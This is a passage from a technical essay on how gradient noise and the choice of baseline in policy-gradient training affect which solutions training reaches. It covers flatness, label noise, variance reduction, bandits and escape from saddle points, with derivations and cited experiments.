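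The derivation assumes a fixed dataset and that each epoch uses every example exactly once, which isn't true of a policy generating fresh responses. It also describes the average over batch orders instead of any single run, and requires $m\alpha$ to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) complements it with modified losses for several consecutive steps on particular batches. These losses also favour keeping later gradients aligned with those at the starting point.

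This effect hardly depends on randomness. Smith and colleagues point out that a run which goes through the batches in one order and then in reverse follows the modified loss without any averaging, to the same order of accuracy. They also compared ordinary SGD with a version that takes 16 smaller steps on each batch before moving to the next. The two have the same noise to first order in the step size, but the smaller steps weaken the penalty. With the step size tuned for each, ordinary SGD reached 93.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the 16-step version reached 88.8%.

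They then added the penalty to the loss explicitly and trained with very small steps. Test accuracy rose, and the best strength for the explicit penalty was $2^{-6}$, the same as the best step size for training without the penalty, so the formula matched a real network rather precisely.

If a model fits every example exactly, all the batch gradients are zero, so the penalty is zero too, whether the solution is flat or sharp. The penalty can still affect which of these solutions training reaches by changing the path, but it has no effect once training has reached one.

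### Label noise and movement along a valley floor

Gradient noise that persists at zero loss can continue to select among solutions. In label-noise SGD, the algorithm adds a random error of $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to an example's label each time it uses that example. The model can never fit these changing errors, so the gradients never vanish.

In a simple model, the zero-loss solutions form the floor of a curved valley. Let $y$ be the position along the floor and $x$ the distance from it, with loss $\tfrac12h(y)x^2$. Noise pushes the parameters up the walls and the gradient brings them back, so $x$ fluctuates around zero. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) describes this balance, which resembles an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back to the centre.

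Nothing pulls the parameters back when they move along the floor, so the effects of small forces add up. The gradient in the $y$ direction is $\tfrac12h'(y)x^2$, which is zero on the floor. But the parameters are almost never exactly there, and $x^2$ is positive on both sides, so the average force points towards the wider part of the valley.

To find the size of the average force along the valley floor, let $\lambda = \alpha\sigma^2/B$. Label noise adds $\alpha\lambda h$ to the variance of $x$ at each step, so a sharper valley has larger noise as well as a stronger pull toward the floor. These balance when the variance of $x$ is $\lambda/(2-\alpha h)$, or about $\lambda/2$ for small steps. The average force is then $\tfrac{\lambda}{4}h'(y)$, the gradient of $\tfrac{\lambda}{4}h(y)$. With many parameters, the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures, replaces $h$.

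The 2019 analysis was local. It showed that the parameters leave a solution if a nearby one has a lower penalty, but only over distances too small to affect the model's predictions. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, chained many such local arguments together. They proved that label-noise SGD comes close to a point where the gradient of $\mathcal{L}+\lambda R$ nearly vanishes, with

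$$R(\theta) = -\frac{1}{2\alpha}\operatorname{tr}\log\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}H\right).$$

For small steps, $R$ is a quarter of the Hessian's trace. With larger steps, it penalizes the sharpest directions more than in proportion to their curvature. A direction with curvature $1/\alpha$ counts about 1.4 times as much as in the trace formula, and one with curvature $1.8/\alpha$ about 2.6 times.

The label noise result is the clearest proof that noise can select a solution, because all the candidates have the same training loss and the noise moves the parameters between them. It doesn't carry over directly to ordinary SGD because, as Damian and colleagues note, minibatch SGD that starts at any zero-loss solution, however poor, stays there because the noise vanishes. Before assuming that baseline noise acts like label noise, one would have to check whether it persists when a policy has reached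 its best reward.

### Shape matters more than amount

Which solution training finds depends on more than the total amount of gradient noise. HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, added noise to large-batch training of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100. Adding Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction to the gradient, with its strength tuned, improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Adding label noise improved it by about 15 and recovered the small-batch result.

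They explain the difference with a model simple enough to prove results about. The model predicts $\sum_j v_j^2x_j$ from an input with $d$ components, using far fewer than $d$ training examples. In the true rule, only $r$ of the parameters $v_j$ are 1 and the rest are 0. Many other settings fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data.

When the label error is $\pm\delta$, its contribution to the update multiplies each $v_j$ by $1\pm\alpha\delta x_j$. The noise in a parameter is therefore proportional to the parameter, which makes unneeded parameters shrink. A number multiplied by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability loses 1% with each pair of opposite steps, and after a thousand steps it is typically below a hundredth of its original size. Once it is close to zero, the noise hardly changes it, so it stays there. Fitting the data keeps the parameters that the true rule needs from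 shrinking to zero.

HaoChen and colleagues proved that label-noise SGD recovers the true rule from an arbitrarily large starting point, given a suitable schedule of step sizes and on the order of $r^2$ examples (ignoring logarithms). Noise-free gradient descent overfits from the same start. Gaussian noise fails even when every true parameter is zero, because it stays at full strength when the parameters are near zero. A number that starts at zero and moves at random by $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ a thousand times typically ends up about 3 away from zero, and this model has too few examples to pull the parameters back in every direction.

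Noise can drive parameters out of sharp valleys, and it can make them drift towards places where the noise itself is weaker. HaoChen and colleagues found that the drift prevented overfitting in their model, since many of the overfitted solutions were not in sharp valleys. Gaussian noise of constant strength can't produce this drift. For baselines, this means that how noise varies between policies could matter more than its strength at any one policy.

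Related work studies diagonal linear networks, in which products of parameters replace the squares. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) argues that noise provably helps training select among their solutions. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend the analysis to any number of layers and to finite step sizes, and quantify how the step size changes the preference for sparse solutions. For networks more generally, *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (2022) describes SGD's uneven noise as an additional loss that depends on flatness.

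### Matching SGD without the noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network could do as well without minibatch noise. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 training images for every step. At first it did much worse than a network trained with SGD, but they closed the gap in stages.

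| Training method | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the length of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also penalizing batch gradient norms, larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The team recovered more than 18 of the 20 missing points before adding any penalty. Most of the apparent benefit of noise was therefore due to optimization, which supports the criticism of the early large-batch experiments. The rest came from adding the penalty in Smith and colleagues' formula, computed over fixed blocks of images, and doubling the step size, which helped only with the penalty in place. Adding the same penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already applies it implicitly.

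Random cropping and flipping of the images still added some noise to these runs. To remove it, the team made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on the enlarged set, with no randomness after initialization. Full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD reached 95.20%.

The result shows that good generalization doesn't require noise, but noise may still have an effect, since replacing it took a penalty designed to imitate it. The full-batch networks were also visibly sharper than the SGD network before these changes and similarly flat after them. The same study also supports the claim about shape. In the original 300-step setting, simple additive noise reduced full-batch accuracy from 75% to 61%, and noise proportional to the gradient raised it only to 79%.

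### When flatness predicts generalization

Even if noise leads training to flatter solutions, those solutions may not be better. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a basic problem with measuring flatness. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights entering such a layer by 10 and dividing all the weights leaving it by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it makes the curvature with respect to the outgoing weights 100 times larger.

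Repeating this rescaling can make any solution as sharp as one likes without changing its predictions, so flatness measured by ordinary curvature can't be what causes generalization. However, *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) notes that rescaling can't make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat, because the largest curvature reaches its minimum when the layers are balanced. A flat solution might therefore still be informative about generalization, even though a sharp one isn't.

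There is at least one plausible reason why flat solutions would generalize well. A network's first layer multiplies the inputs by weights, so changing the weights slightly is much like changing the input slightly. A solution that tolerates small changes to its weights will therefore tend to give similar answers to similar inputs. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) develops this connection and concludes that flatness isn't necessary for generalization but could still be sufficient.

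The 2025 paper on logistic loss shows that, for classifiers, flatness isn't sufficient for generalization either. Logistic loss, the usual loss for choosing between two classes, flattens out as the network becomes more confident. Its curvature with respect to the network's output falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.001 at 0.999. For any labels, including meaningless ones, the paper describes a network that fits them with extreme confidence and is arbitrarily flat. Gradient descent with a constant step size didn't reach such solutions in the paper's experiments. Under assumptions that those experiments support, flatness did imply generalization within some regions of the data.

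Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that sharp solutions can generalize well. In artificial classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes made the solution sharper even when the network classified new data perfectly. Some functions are inherently sharper than others, and the correct function for a task may be one of them.

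Flatness may still partly predict generalization if it is measured better. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) uses a soft rank of the Hessian, which roughly counts the directions with appreciable curvature instead of adding the curvatures up. Shoham and Mor-Yosef show that this measure captures the expected gap between training and test performance when two conditions hold. The model must be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, and its errors and confidence must be unrelated to how its outputs respond to the parameters. The soft rank also estimates the gap reliably for uncalibrated models that aren't too overconfident. These results don't justify treating a flatter solution as better without also checking what function it computes and how confident it is.

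### Removing noise with control variates

Label noise adds noise and large batches average it away. A baseline does something else: it subtracts a quantity that is correlated with the noise and has a known average. Statisticians call such a quantity a control variate. The closest supervised counterpart is SVRG, short for stochastic variance reduced gradient. From time to time, it saves a copy of the parameters, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and computes their gradient on the whole training set. For each later batch $k$, it uses

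$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_k(\theta) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_k(\theta_{\text{old}}) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

The last two terms cancel on average, so the expected gradient is unchanged. Just after $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is saved, a batch with an unusual gradient at $\theta$ has nearly the same gradient at $\theta_{\text{old}}$, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the noise. If noise selects solutions, a network trained this way should reach a different solution.

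SVRG hardly removes any noise in large networks. *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* (Defazio and Bottou, 2018) measured the variance directly. In a small network with 62,000 parameters, SVRG reduced it by a factor of two to four early in training. In two networks with about 1.5 million parameters or more, the parameters moved so quickly that the saved gradients were soon out of date. Until the first reduction in step size, at epoch 150, SVRG increased the variance for most of each epoch, at times nearly doubling it. The larger networks also trained slightly more slowly with SVRG, but because the noise was still present, this result doesn't show what happens without it.

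Defazio and Bottou also tried starting with SGD and switching to SVRG partway through training, since SVRG seemed to help only late. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and switched after 20, 40, 60 or 80 epochs. None of these switches improved test accuracy over SGD alone.

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023) improved SVRG in *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective* by multiplying its correction by a coefficient that falls steadily to zero over training. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a modern convolutional network, this reduced the gradient variance for about the first ten epochs and had no effect on it afterwards. They then trained six networks on ImageNet.

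| Network | Change in training loss | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, reduced variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-F | −0.020 | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| ViT-T | −0.028 | 73.9% | 74.2% |
| Swin-F | −0.035 | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| Mixer-S | −0.052 | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| ViT-B | −0.011 | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.002 | 83.7% | 83.1% |

Training loss fell for all six networks, but accuracy on new images rose for three, stayed level for one and fell for two. We would expect accuracy to fall if the missing noise had been a useful regularizer. ConvNeXt-B is the most interesting case because its accuracy fell by 0.6 points with almost no change in training loss. Yin and colleagues suggest that the larger networks may need their explicit regularization adjusted, which is consistent with the noise having acted as a regularizer.

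By contrast, in their other results, on eight smaller image datasets, reduced variance improved accuracy on seven and left it unchanged on the eighth. The largest gain mentioned was 5 points, on a set of pet photographs. The team chose the best of three starting coefficients for each dataset, which slightly favours the method, but a strong benefit from early noise should still have appeared on at least one of them. The comparisons cover only loss and accuracy, so they can't show whether the networks reached flatter or sharper solutions.

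Theory is of little help here. *Learning Theory of the SVRG* (2026) reports that very few studies have examined how SVRG generalizes, and its bounds cover only convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys to choose between.

In *Towards Better Generalization*, Jin, Lin and Zhang (2019) deliberately increased gradient noise by reversing the sign of the correction in a minibatch version of SVRG. They did this after examining gradient norms that they regarded as indicators of flatness. The reversal adds noise wherever the saved gradients resemble the current ones. The altered method generalized better than the original, and in some cases better than SGD. This is the nearest supervised parallel to the idea that a poor baseline might have a useful side effect, though better accuracy alone doesn't establish that the extra noise led training to a flatter solution.

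## How baseline noise acts on a policy that generates its own data

A policy's training data change with every update, which matters for two of the mechanisms from supervised learning. The penalty that Smith and colleagues derived depends on training in passes over a fixed dataset, and label noise selects among solutions only because it never vanishes. A few short calculations show how far baseline noise can have either effect.

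### The effect of one noisy step

The derivation below is original and does not come from the literature, though it needs nothing beyond a Taylor series. Let $\hat g$ be the sampled gradient, which equals the true gradient $g$ plus noise with mean zero and covariance $C(b)$. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the expected reward $J$. Its eigenvalues are zero or negative at a peak. Expanding $J(\theta+\alpha\hat g)$ to second order in the step size $\alpha$ and averaging over the sampling gives

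$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta+\alpha\hat g)] - J(\theta) \approx \alpha\lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,g^\top Hg + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\left(HC(b)\right).$$

Only the last term depends on the baseline. Near a peak, it is a penalty that sums, over all directions, the curvature times the noise in each direction. This penalty is how noise could favour flat policies.

The one-step bound is cruder than the expansion because it multiplies all the noise by the largest curvature the surface could have. In the expansion, noise along a flat direction doesn't change expected reward, and noise along a direction in which reward curves upwards increases it.

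The best baseline for the next step is therefore not always the one with the least noise. The last term is quadratic in $b$, and its turning point is

$$b = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,u^\top Hu]}{\mathbb{E}[u^\top Hu]},$$

where $u$ is the score and $R$ the reward. This is the minimum-variance formula with curvature in place of squared length. If the denominator is negative, this baseline costs the least. If it is positive, this baseline is the *worst* choice, and moving away from it in either direction helps for as long as the expansion holds.

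A cost at a sharp peak doesn't yet mean that training moves to a flatter one. That takes at least two steps, because the first step's noise has to change the gradient that the second step follows. The average second step is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla J(\theta+\alpha\hat g)] \approx \alpha g + \alpha^2Hg + \frac{\alpha^3}{2}\nabla\operatorname{tr}(HM), \qquad M = gg^\top + C(b),$$

with $M$ held constant when taking the gradient. The part with $C(b)$ pushes towards places where the noise costs less, which near a peak means flatter ones. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* describes a supervised counterpart, in which adding Gaussian noise to the parameters before each gradient step penalizes curvature.

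With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.01, the push is weak, of order one millionth per step, so moving a unit distance along a ridge of equally good policies would take about a million steps. The push is stronger if the noise persists, because the parameters' fluctuations across the ridge then build up until the gradient balances them. It is then of order $\alpha^2$, as with label noise, and moving the same distance takes about ten thousand steps. The strength of the push therefore depends heavily on whether the noise is still there when the policy is good.

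### Why fresh rollouts lose the supervised penalty

In supervised training the variance penalty arises at order $\alpha^2$ without any build-up. In the calculation with two batches, it came from the terms $H_1g_1$ and $H_2g_2$, which were missing because each batch appeared only once. Now suppose the algorithm draws each batch independently, so that the same one can come up twice. The four possible pairs are equally likely, and the average second-order movement is

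$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4}\left(H_1g_1 + H_1g_2 + H_2g_1 + H_2g_2\right) = \alpha^2\bar H\bar g,$$

where the bars denote averages over the two batches. The differences between batches have dropped out.

Fresh rollouts behave like independent draws. The first update changes the distribution of the second sample, but the second sampled gradient is still an unbiased estimate of the true gradient at the new parameters. To this order, the average path therefore follows the gradient of $J - \tfrac{\alpha}{4}\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$ whichever baseline is used.

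Papers disagree about whether SGD penalizes gradient covariance when it samples with replacement. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) finds that sampling without replacement adds such a penalty relative to sampling with replacement, which fits the calculation above. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) attributes a similar penalty to sampling with replacement too, by analogy with the formula of Smith and colleagues. The two-batch calculation doesn't support that analogy at second order in the step size.

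Language-model training is a mixed case. The prompts often come from a fixed list that the algorithm works through in passes, so noise from the choice of prompts can produce the supervised penalty, but no baseline affects that noise. The full version of GRPO also makes several updates on each set of responses (Suk and Duan, 2026, *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*). This reuse could restore some of the penalty from noise that the baseline does affect.

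### Noise that fades as the policy settles

For a softmax policy with one parameter per action, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the parameters, the average squared length of the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2 = 1 - \sum_a\pi(a)^2.$$

For a softmax policy, the expected squared norm of the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits is one minus the sum of the squared action probabilities. This is 0.9 with ten equally likely actions and below 0.02 once one action has a probability of 0.99. If rewards and baselines are bounded, the noise must shrink with it. Training typically makes a policy more deterministic as it improves, so the noise fades near many optima.

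*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a convergence proof. A bandit is a problem with a single state, in which the policy repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms. If no two arms have the same average reward, the mean squared length of the sampled gradient is at most a constant times the length of the true gradient. The curvature of $J$ is at most three times the length of the true gradient. Multiplying the two bounds shows that the expected loss from noise shrinks at least as fast as the squared length of the true gradient, and so at least as fast as the gain from the gradient step.

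The policy with two actions that pay 1 and 0 illustrates this. The table uses the value baseline and leaves out the step size, which multiplies the gain by $\alpha$ and the loss by $\alpha^2$.

| Probability of the better action | Noise variance | Curvature | Noise cost | Gain from the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0576 | −0.072 | 0.0021 | 0.0081 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | −0.0097 | 0.000046 | 0.000098 |
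| 0.999 | 0.0010 | −0.0010 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000010 |

The harm from the noise approaches half the step size times the gain, and both the harm and the gain vanish. This noise is more like minibatch noise in a network that fits all its training examples than like label noise. Mei and colleagues draw the same parallel, but point out that the noise vanishes in the network because it fits every example, and in a softmax policy because the probabilities hardly respond to the parameters any more.

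They concluded that training converges to the best arm with probability 1, even with a constant step size, and that a baseline improves only the constants. Their proof allows only a tiny step size, about 0.000008 for ten arms whose closest average rewards differ by 0.1, with rewards between −1 and 1. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence to an optimal policy for any constant step size. So in a bandit with one best arm, all bounded baselines eventually lead to the same policy under the ordinary gradient.

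Convergence can take a long time, though. Mei and colleagues ran ten-armed bandits in which the best arm started with a probability of only 0.03 or 0.02, and found, unexpectedly, that subtracting the average past reward made training slower. They attribute this to the baseline being close to the reward of a mediocre arm that the policy keeps choosing, so the best arm gets less reinforcement when it is chosen. But the baseline also reduces how much the best arm is pushed down when another arm is chosen, and the two effects cancel on average. If the slowdown is real and not an accident of the runs, it must come from the noise. A run that stopped early could then end with a different policy, even though training with or without the baseline would eventually reach the same one.

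Flatness is also a poor sign of quality here. Since the gradient bounds the curvature, every nearly deterministic policy is flat, including one that nearly always chooses a bad arm. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows how slow training can be near such policies. Under the exact gradient, an arm's parameter changes at a rate proportional to the arm's probability, so the probability of a rare good arm grows very slowly. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, training took more than 7,000 iterations to escape a suboptimal policy.

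Whether the noise fades as the policy becomes more deterministic depends on the algorithm. For the two-action policy, Chung and colleagues calculate a variance of $(1-p-b)^2/(p(1-p))$ under the natural policy gradient, which rescales steps by the inverse Fisher information. At $p = 0.99$ with the value baseline, this variance is 97, compared with 0.0095 for the ordinary gradient. The growing noise can accompany convergence to an inferior policy.

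GRPO also makes the noise fade less, though its effect is milder. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $q$. Suk and Duan show that the expected gradient is $q(1-q)$ times the difference between the average scores of right and wrong responses. The variance of the advantage is also $q(1-q)$, which is 0.0099 at a success rate of 99%. GRPO divides the advantage by its standard deviation, which brings the variance back to 1. At this success rate, 92% of groups of eight contain only right responses, so all their advantages are zero and they produce no update. The remaining groups produce large updates. Suk and Duan also show that with a fixed learning rate the success rate can stall below 100%, so a real run may never reach the point where the noise is gone.

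### Two equally good arms

The convergence result for bandits says nothing about which of two equally good policies training prefers, because it assumes that no two arms tie. Take a bandit in which both arms pay exactly 1. A policy with one parameter $\theta$ chooses A with probability $p$, given by the logistic function. The sampled gradient is $(1-b)(1-p)$ after A and $-(1-b)p$ after B. Its mean is zero for any baseline, and its variance is

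$$(1-b)^2\,p(1-p).$$

Without a baseline, the policy moves erratically. The table lists the runs that begin with A, with $\theta = 0$ initially and a step size of 1.

| Actions sampled | $\theta$ | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| A, A | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| A, B | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| A, A, A | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| A, A, B | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Each time the policy samples an arm, it becomes more likely to sample that arm again. As a result, 44% of runs choose the same arm three times in a row, compared with 25% for a policy that kept each arm's probability at one half. With a baseline of 1, every update is zero and the policy does not change. The usual choices, which are the value baseline, the minimum-variance baseline and the group mean, all equal 1 here, so each of them prevents the policy from wandering.

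The formula shows that the choice of baseline can determine whether noise moves a policy among equally good alternatives. It doesn't show that noise favors flat policies, because the expected reward is 1 everywhere and so has no curvature, and the average value of $\theta$ never changes.

Some mathematical models of policy gradients leave this effect out. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) replaces the discrete updates with a continuous process that removes the randomness from sampling actions. In the equal-arms bandit, rewards are fixed, so action sampling is the only source of randomness. Lattimore also remarks that for softmax policies on bandits with Gaussian rewards, only the two-arm case is properly understood.

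The earlier policy with three actions, of which A and B pay 1 and C pays 0, is a more realistic example. Suppose training has raised the probabilities of A and B to 0.45 each and left C with 0.1. The variances are then:

| Baseline | A against B | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 0.451 |
| Minimum-variance, 0.79 | 0.019 | 0.084 |
| Value, 0.90 | 0.0045 | 0.091 |

Without a baseline, nearly all the noise is in the choice between the two good arms. The minimum-variance and value baselines differ by only 8% in total noise, but the minimum-variance baseline leaves more than four times as much noise in that choice as the value baseline does.

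Expected reward also curves upwards along the direction between the two good arms, A and B. If both parameters start at zero, raising A's by 1 and lowering B's by 1 changes the sum of their exponentials from 2 to 3.09, so C becomes less likely and the expected reward rises. Noise along this direction therefore increases the expected reward in the expansion. A softmax policy reaches its best reward only as some parameter differences go to infinity, so at any finite point it can be wrong to picture a peak that curves downwards on all sides.

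Once noise has made one of the good arms slightly more likely, the expected gradient widens the gap. Mei and colleagues show that with tied best arms and a worse alternative, the exact softmax update increases the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller one at every step. The increments shrink as the bad arm's probability falls, but their sum diverges, so the probability of one good arm approaches 1. Early noise could therefore affect which arm the policy settles on, even if the noise later vanishes.

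Language models can write a correct answer in many ways, so different responses often earn the same reward. A model that always answers correctly can still be quite random in its wording, and if it is, its scores don't shrink. With no baseline and a reward of 1 for every response, the noise covariance is then the full Fisher information. This noise persists at the best reward, as label noise had to in order to select among solutions. Using the group mean as the baseline removes the noise, because every advantage is zero.

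Even persistent noise may have little curvature to act on. With rewards of 0 and 1, the Hessian of $J$ is minus the Hessian of the failure probability, and the wrong responses contribute to that in proportion to their probabilities. If scores are at most $G$ long and change by at most $L_u$ per unit of parameter distance, then

$$\lVert H\rVert \le (1-J)(G^2+L_u).$$

Every policy with a low enough failure rate is therefore flat. But $G^2$ is enormous in a large model, so the bound still allows considerable curvature at a success rate of 99%.

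*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training language models with deliberately corrupted rewards. It does not measure flatness or curvature, and it treats any connection between the noise and flatness as a hypothesis. It offers a simpler explanation for why training tolerated the corruption. Flipping the rewards of a whole group reverses its normalized advantages, but if this happens to fewer than half the groups, the average update (before clipping) still points in the right direction.

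### Leaving saddle points

Noise is more clearly useful at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but reward still curves upwards in some direction. A run without noise that starts exactly on the saddle never leaves. Any noise along the upward direction creates a small displacement, which each later step multiplies by $1+\alpha\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction.

Training needs some noise to escape, but only a little. If $\alpha\lambda = 0.01$, a displacement grows tenfold in about 231 steps. Cutting the noise variance by a factor of a hundred makes the initial displacement ten times smaller, which delays the escape by those same 231 steps. Ordinary reductions in variance should therefore cause only a modest delay, while removing the noise completely could prevent the escape.

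*Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* (2018) introduced a condition that guarantees enough noise in the right direction, called correlated negative curvature. The name comes from minimizing a loss, where the escape direction is the one that curves downwards. It lets ordinary sampling noise replace the random perturbations that earlier methods added on purpose. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, applied it to reinforcement learning. For a policy, it requires a constant $c > 0$ such that, at all parameters,

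$$\mathbb{E}\left[(v\cdot\hat g)^2\right] \ge c,$$

where $v$ is the unit vector along which reward curves upwards most strongly. At a saddle, where the true gradient is zero, the left side is the noise variance along $v$.

To guarantee the condition without a baseline, Zhang and colleagues assume that rewards are either all positive or all negative, with absolute value at least $r_{\min} > 0$, so every sampled return also has absolute value at least $r_{\min}$. They also assume that the Fisher information is at least $f > 0$ in every direction. Together, these assumptions give $c = r_{\min}^2f$.

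Most tasks can meet the first requirement by adding a constant to every reward, which doesn't change which policies are optimal. In a one-step problem, adding 10 to each reward is the same as subtracting a baseline of −10. The method's escape noise therefore comes from what is normally considered a bad baseline. Over many steps the equivalence is looser, because Zhang and colleagues estimate returns from rollouts that stop at random times. With their discount factor of 0.97, adding 10 to each reward adds a random amount to the estimated return, with a mean of 333 and a standard deviation of 190. This amount doesn't depend on the sampled action, so it acts as a randomly varying baseline.

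The second requirement can fail even for a simple policy. Suppose a policy chooses between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and the probability of choosing the first is the logistic function of $w_1w_2$, the product of two weights. When both weights are zero, a small change to either one alone has no effect, so the score is zero for both actions and the policy gradient has no noise under any baseline. This point is a saddle, because raising both weights together increases the expected reward. Deep networks also multiply weights together, so they can fail the Fisher assumption at the saddles where noise is needed.

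Under these assumptions, together with bounds on how fast the scores and their derivatives change, Zhang and colleagues prove that a modified policy-gradient algorithm escapes saddles. The algorithm uses a small constant step size but takes a larger step at regular intervals to amplify the noise. With a chosen probability $1-\delta$, it returns a policy at which the gradient is at most $\varepsilon$ and no upward curvature exceeds a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The bound on the number of steps grows as $\varepsilon^{-9}/(\delta c)$, ignoring logarithms and other constants, so making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the bound by a billion. If every saddle has a direction of strictly upward curvature, such a policy is an approximate local optimum. The theorem doesn't establish which local optimum training reaches, or whether it is flat.

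Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the policy has to swing upright. The original rewards were all negative, between about −17.2 and −0.5. For comparison, the team added 10 to every reward, which made some positive, and ran the algorithm 30 times in each setting without a baseline. With rewards of both signs, the average return was lower and varied more between runs. The team suggests that the runs got stuck at different saddles or other stationary points.

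That may be right, but the shift also changed the amount of noise in the opposite direction for good policies. The table gives the discounted return for a pendulum that stays still in one position with no force applied.

| Position | Original return | Return after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging down | −346 | −12 |
| Upright | −17 | 317 |

Without a baseline, the gradient estimate multiplies the score by the return. Near a policy that keeps the pendulum upright, the shift makes the return 19 times as large and the noise variance roughly 360 times as large. Too much noise around good policies could therefore explain the worse results just as well as too little noise at saddles. Moreover, mixed rewards violate only the assumption used to prove the condition, so the condition itself may still have held. The experiment tracked returns and gradient norms, but separating the two explanations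 would require measuring the curvature and the noise along the escape direction.

### Whether a better baseline can remove the escape noise

Zhang and colleagues also prove the condition for two estimators that use a baseline. At first this is puzzling, because a good baseline cancels the large returns that the first proof relied on. The answer is in the details of their estimator. It samples a return $\hat Q$ for the chosen action and, from a separate rollout, an estimate $\hat V$ of the state's value. For a given state and action, the average squared difference is

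$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat Q-\hat V)^2\right] = (Q-V)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat Q) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat V).$$

The proof allows the first term, the squared advantage, to be zero. The condition still holds because the two variances have a positive lower bound. The rollouts stop at random times, so returns vary even in a task that gives a reward of exactly 1 at every step. In the pendulum task with its original rewards, the bound is about 86 for each variance. The second estimator replaces the sampled return with the immediate reward plus an estimated value of the next state, and relies on the same kind of variance.

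Replacing $\hat V$ with the exact value would remove one variance and leave the other, so the condition would survive. If the return were exact as well, only the advantage would remain. A small example shows that this can break the condition. Let a policy have one parameter $x$ and four actions:

| Action | Reward | Probability | Score at $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $1/4 + x$ | 4 |
| B | 0 | $1/4 - x$ | −4 |
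| C | 1 | $1/4 + x^2$ | 0 |
| D | −1 | $1/4 - x^2$ | 0 |

The expected reward is $2x^2$, so the policy at $x = 0$ is the worst available, and moving in either direction improves it. If the baseline is the exact value at that point, which is 0, A and B give no update because their rewards equal the baseline, and C and D give none because their scores are zero. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, although the Fisher information is 8. Any other constant baseline $b$ leaves a gradient variance of $8b^2$, and this noise starts moving the policy away from $x = 0$. Adding 2 to every reward makes all the rewards positive, and using no baseline then gives a variance of 32.

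Training would get permanently stuck only at exactly $x = 0$. At $x = 0.01$ the expected gradient is 0.04, so the policy moves away even without noise. An exact baseline can therefore break the guarantee, but this probably does little harm in practice unless initialization or a symmetry puts the policy exactly on such a point.

Estimated baselines are safer here because of their errors. Suppose the algorithm samples A and C and subtracts their average reward of 0.5. A then has an advantage of −0.5, and its non-zero score produces an update. In this example, the group mean supplies escape noise even when a program grades every response correctly.

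In the pendulum experiments, the estimator with a sampled value baseline got higher returns than the version without a baseline, while the one that used the next state's estimated value got lower returns. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a baseline doesn't always reduce variance in this task. All three versions satisfy the condition under the paper's assumptions, so the condition alone can't explain why their returns differ.

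### From one peak to another

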